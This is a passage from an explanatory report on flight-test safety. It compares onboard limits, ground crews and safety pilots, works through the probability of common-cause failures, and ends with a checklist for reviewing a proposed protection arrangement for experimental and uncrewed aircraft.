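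The time and knowledge tests together suggest where a protection belongs:

| Time to harm | Someone can write the rule in advance | Recognising the fault takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Onboard limit | No good protection; change the test |
| Minutes | Onboard limit or ground alarm, depending on where the data are | Ground crew |

Changing the test can mean flying higher, moving other aircraft away or taking smaller steps. These measures also reduce the harm from faults nobody has thought of, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the cause.

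An operator doesn't always need to diagnose a fault to act on it. At Archer, the operator first commands the aircraft to return home. If it doesn't, the operator can command it to divert or land immediately, and finally use a separate termination system. The operator only has to see that the aircraft isn't following the last command. These steps take time, though, and an immediate landing could put the aircraft down in a field where a farmer has parked a tractor.

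### When two protections fail together

Suppose an onboard limit misses 1 hazard in 100, and so does the control room. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same hazard is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats both. The calculation becomes:

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925

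The shared causes make a double miss almost eleven times as likely, although each layer's own miss rate is unchanged. They also limit the value of adding more layers. The table assumes that each layer misses 1 hazard in 100 and that a shared cause defeats every layer.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
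| 1% | About 1 in 5,050 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | About 1 in 1,690 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | About 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of the misses share a cause, adding a third layer barely changes the combined miss rate. Removing half of the shared causes helps much more, cutting the miss rate for two layers from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,690. A team with money for one improvement should probably look for shared causes before it buys another monitor.

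The tenth is only an illustration, and a team can't easily measure the real share. To show directly that two layers together let through fewer than 1 hazard in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 trials in which the layers never both missed. Teams therefore tend to estimate each layer's miss rate separately and multiply the two, so the result is only as reliable as the assumption that the layers fail independently.

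Several kinds of shared cause are worth looking for:

- **The same sensor.** On the X-31, one iced-up tube supplied false airspeed to the pilot, the flight computers and the control room.
- **The same model of the aircraft.** A team may use one simulation both to set an onboard load limit and to tell engineers which readings to expect. If the real wing is weaker than the simulated one, the limit and the engineers will accept the same dangerous load.
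- **The same wrong assumption in the safety review.** If the reviewers accept that icing can't happen, nobody will write an onboard limit for it or assign an engineer to watch for it.
- **The same place on the aircraft.** Archer's smaller prototype had six independent battery strings in one pack, so a failure in one could affect the others. Its larger prototype had six separate packs.

Human behaviour can also link ground and onboard protections. After fifty flights in which an onboard limit worked, engineers on the ground may pay less attention to the readings it covers, and so be less alert if it later fails.

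The team can look for shared causes of failure by listing the sensors, power supply, software, aircraft model and main assumptions behind each protection, then marking anything that appears more than once. It can then disable or falsify each shared item in a simulator and see which protections still work. A wrong assumption is harder to find this way because the same people may have built it into the simulator. Someone from outside the programme has a better chance of noticing it.

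### Ground crew, safety pilot and onboard limits

No published study compares all three protections on the same aircraft. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| | Ground crew | Safety pilot | Onboard limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Several seconds at best; tens of seconds for an unexpected fault | Roughly one to three seconds when alert | A fraction of a second to begin acting |
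| Faults recognised | Wide range, including slow trends and unlisted faults that telemetry shows | Wide range, including motion, noise and the view outside; less detailed data | Only faults that designers listed and sensors can measure |
| Dependence on radio | Complete on an uncrewed aircraft | None for taking over | None, unless they need data from the ground |
| False interventions | Usually cost one test point; can destroy the aircraft if someone ends the flight | May stop a safe manoeuvre that feels alarming | Can be frequent if limits are tight or sensors noisy |
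| Cost | A trained team for every flight | Scarce pilots, a cockpit and a life at risk | Expensive to develop and prove, cheap to use again |
| Many aircraft at once | Scales poorly | Needs a pilot in each aircraft | Scales well, but copies any mistake to every aircraft |

The number of people needed on the ground depends heavily on the aircraft. Archer's minimum crew is six people: a pilot, a test director, three engineers and an observer who keeps the aircraft in sight. *Control Room Lessons Learned* describes techniques from the F-35 test force at Edwards, which had more than 100 engineers, though they wouldn't all have worked on one flight.

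A safety pilot also has a personal stake in the result. AEROSPACE's *Remote pilots and 'shared fates'* points out that a remote pilot makes decisions about the aircraft without sharing its fate. Physical danger could make a safety pilot more attentive, but it could also make them take over too early. A remote operator may find it easier to let a harmless test point finish, or to sacrifice the aircraft to protect people on the ground. Neither effect has been measured well, so a team shouldn't rely on either.

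### How test pilots compare the options

In a talk published by the Flight Test Safety Committee, Serhan, an engineer, and Williamson, a test pilot, compared three ways of flying a prototype. An onboard pilot uses physical controls in the cockpit, and a remote pilot uses similar controls on the ground. In what they call autonomous piloting, someone on the ground uses a keyboard and mouse to send commands such as "take off" or "return home".

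Tolerance of unforeseen failures is probably the biggest advantage of an onboard pilot. A pilot has some chance of working out how to fly a damaged aircraft in a way its designers never planned. An autonomous aircraft will probably cope badly with a failure that nobody programmed it to handle. The pilot can also fly five knots faster when an engineer asks, if that speed is within the approved limits.

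On Archer's autonomous prototypes, changing a flight plan meant changing the software, which took two or three days. The team reduced this problem by loading several versions of each plan in advance. But if the wind changed during a flight, the operator couldn't change the landing direction.

In return, the aircraft flew each test point almost identically every time. This helped with noise measurements, which required the aircraft to pass the microphones at an exact speed and rate of climb. The team could also accept more risk to the aircraft and move faster because nobody was aboard.

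Remote piloting lets a person take over and fly by hand, but Serhan and Williamson note that it needs a fast, high-capacity radio link, extra cameras and a ground cockpit that may have no use after the tests. If the link fails, the aircraft loses its pilot. Under manual control, the aircraft can also go places the team didn't plan. Archer could promise air traffic controllers that its autonomous prototype would stay inside a fixed block of airspace, which made approval easier.

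Removing the pilot can also change who decides how much risk to accept. Williamson had earlier tested a Black Hawk helicopter with nobody aboard. The team flew it from the edge of a military airfield directly out over an empty gunnery range, so a crash could destroy the helicopter but not hurt anyone. The company's chief executive made the decision because the main risk was to the company and its money.

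Serhan and Williamson think the choice depends on the data a programme needs, and they don't recommend one option over the other. They think the whole company has to decide at the start because each option requires different equipment and software. Their account is based on practical experience rather than a controlled comparison. Archer flew two autonomous prototypes over four years, but neither speaker had direct experience of remote piloting, so that part of the comparison is weaker. The committee asks readers to treat such talks as background material rather than company statements.

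### Keeping people central or moving protection aboard

One reason to keep people central is that an experimental aircraft is likely to have faults that nobody foresaw, and people can use information that no rule included. They can also judge whether an automatic response that correctly follows its rules, such as a sharp turn away from one aircraft, makes sense when it would send the test aircraft towards another.

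Remote pilots tend to want authority over avoidance manoeuvres. Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2020), in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, asked 16 military drone pilots about a collision-avoidance system they had used in a simulator. The software chose an escape manoeuvre and entered it in the control station, but the pilot had to click "Send". Most accepted this arrangement and opposed letting the software carry out the manoeuvre alone, because they wanted to be able to prevent an undesirable response.

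These preferences don't show that the pilots would make better decisions than the software. The rules gave them 5 seconds to send the initial manoeuvre and 2.5 seconds for later changes. In 2.5 seconds, a pilot can confirm a command but has little time to judge it. If pilots nearly always click "Send", the step adds delay and a chance of missing the alert, but little judgement. A team should find out how often pilots correctly reject the software's choice before treating the click as a safety layer.

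The first reasons to put protections on the aircraft are speed and the risk of losing the radio link. Luuk van Dijk, of the Swiss company Daedalean, argued that a remotely piloted aircraft needs some autonomy anyway, because it must find the least bad place to land if the link fails (AIN's *New aircraft developers weigh case autonomous operations* (2020)). Daedalean was developing autonomous flight technology and had an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound. If the onboard protection must work during the worst radio failure, the team has to prove that it does, whether or not a ground crew is also watching.

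Onboard protection still relies on human judgement, but engineers make the decisions earlier, when they choose the limits and recovery manoeuvres. They have weeks to check those decisions instead of seconds. The extra time helps with hazards they understand, but not with any they missed.

People on the ground can still protect the flight while the radio link is working, even though the aircraft must look after itself when the link is lost. They can compare the aircraft's position with radar, question an odd decision and refuse to clear the next test point.

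For an uncrewed test jet, the division suggested earlier for safety trips is also a sensible starting point for other hazards. The jet recovers by itself, and people on the ground decide whether to continue. The team can move more decisions aboard as it learns which faults occur and can write reliable rules for them. Throughout, the team should keep an independent source of position data on the ground.

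### A checklist for a proposed arrangement

1. For each hazard, which protection finishes before the harm occurs? Ask for every part of the time calculation, including recovery.
2. Did the team measure its response times with unannounced faults? The slowest responses matter more than the average.
3. Which reading reveals the hazard, and does the protection receive it from a source that will still be correct during the fault?
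4. Which hazards develop too fast for people and are too hard to write as a rule? The team should have changed the test to deal with them.
5. What do the protections share? Include sensors, power, software, the aircraft model and assumptions from the safety review.
6. How often has each onboard limit acted needlessly, and what could its recovery manoeuvre hit?
7. What happens if a spoken call goes wrong? *Unsafe Communication* lists four possibilities: nobody makes the call, its content is wrong, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough.
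8. If the command link fails at the worst moment of the test, which protections still work, and are they enough?
9. After an onboard limit acts, who decides whether the test continues, and what evidence does that person need?
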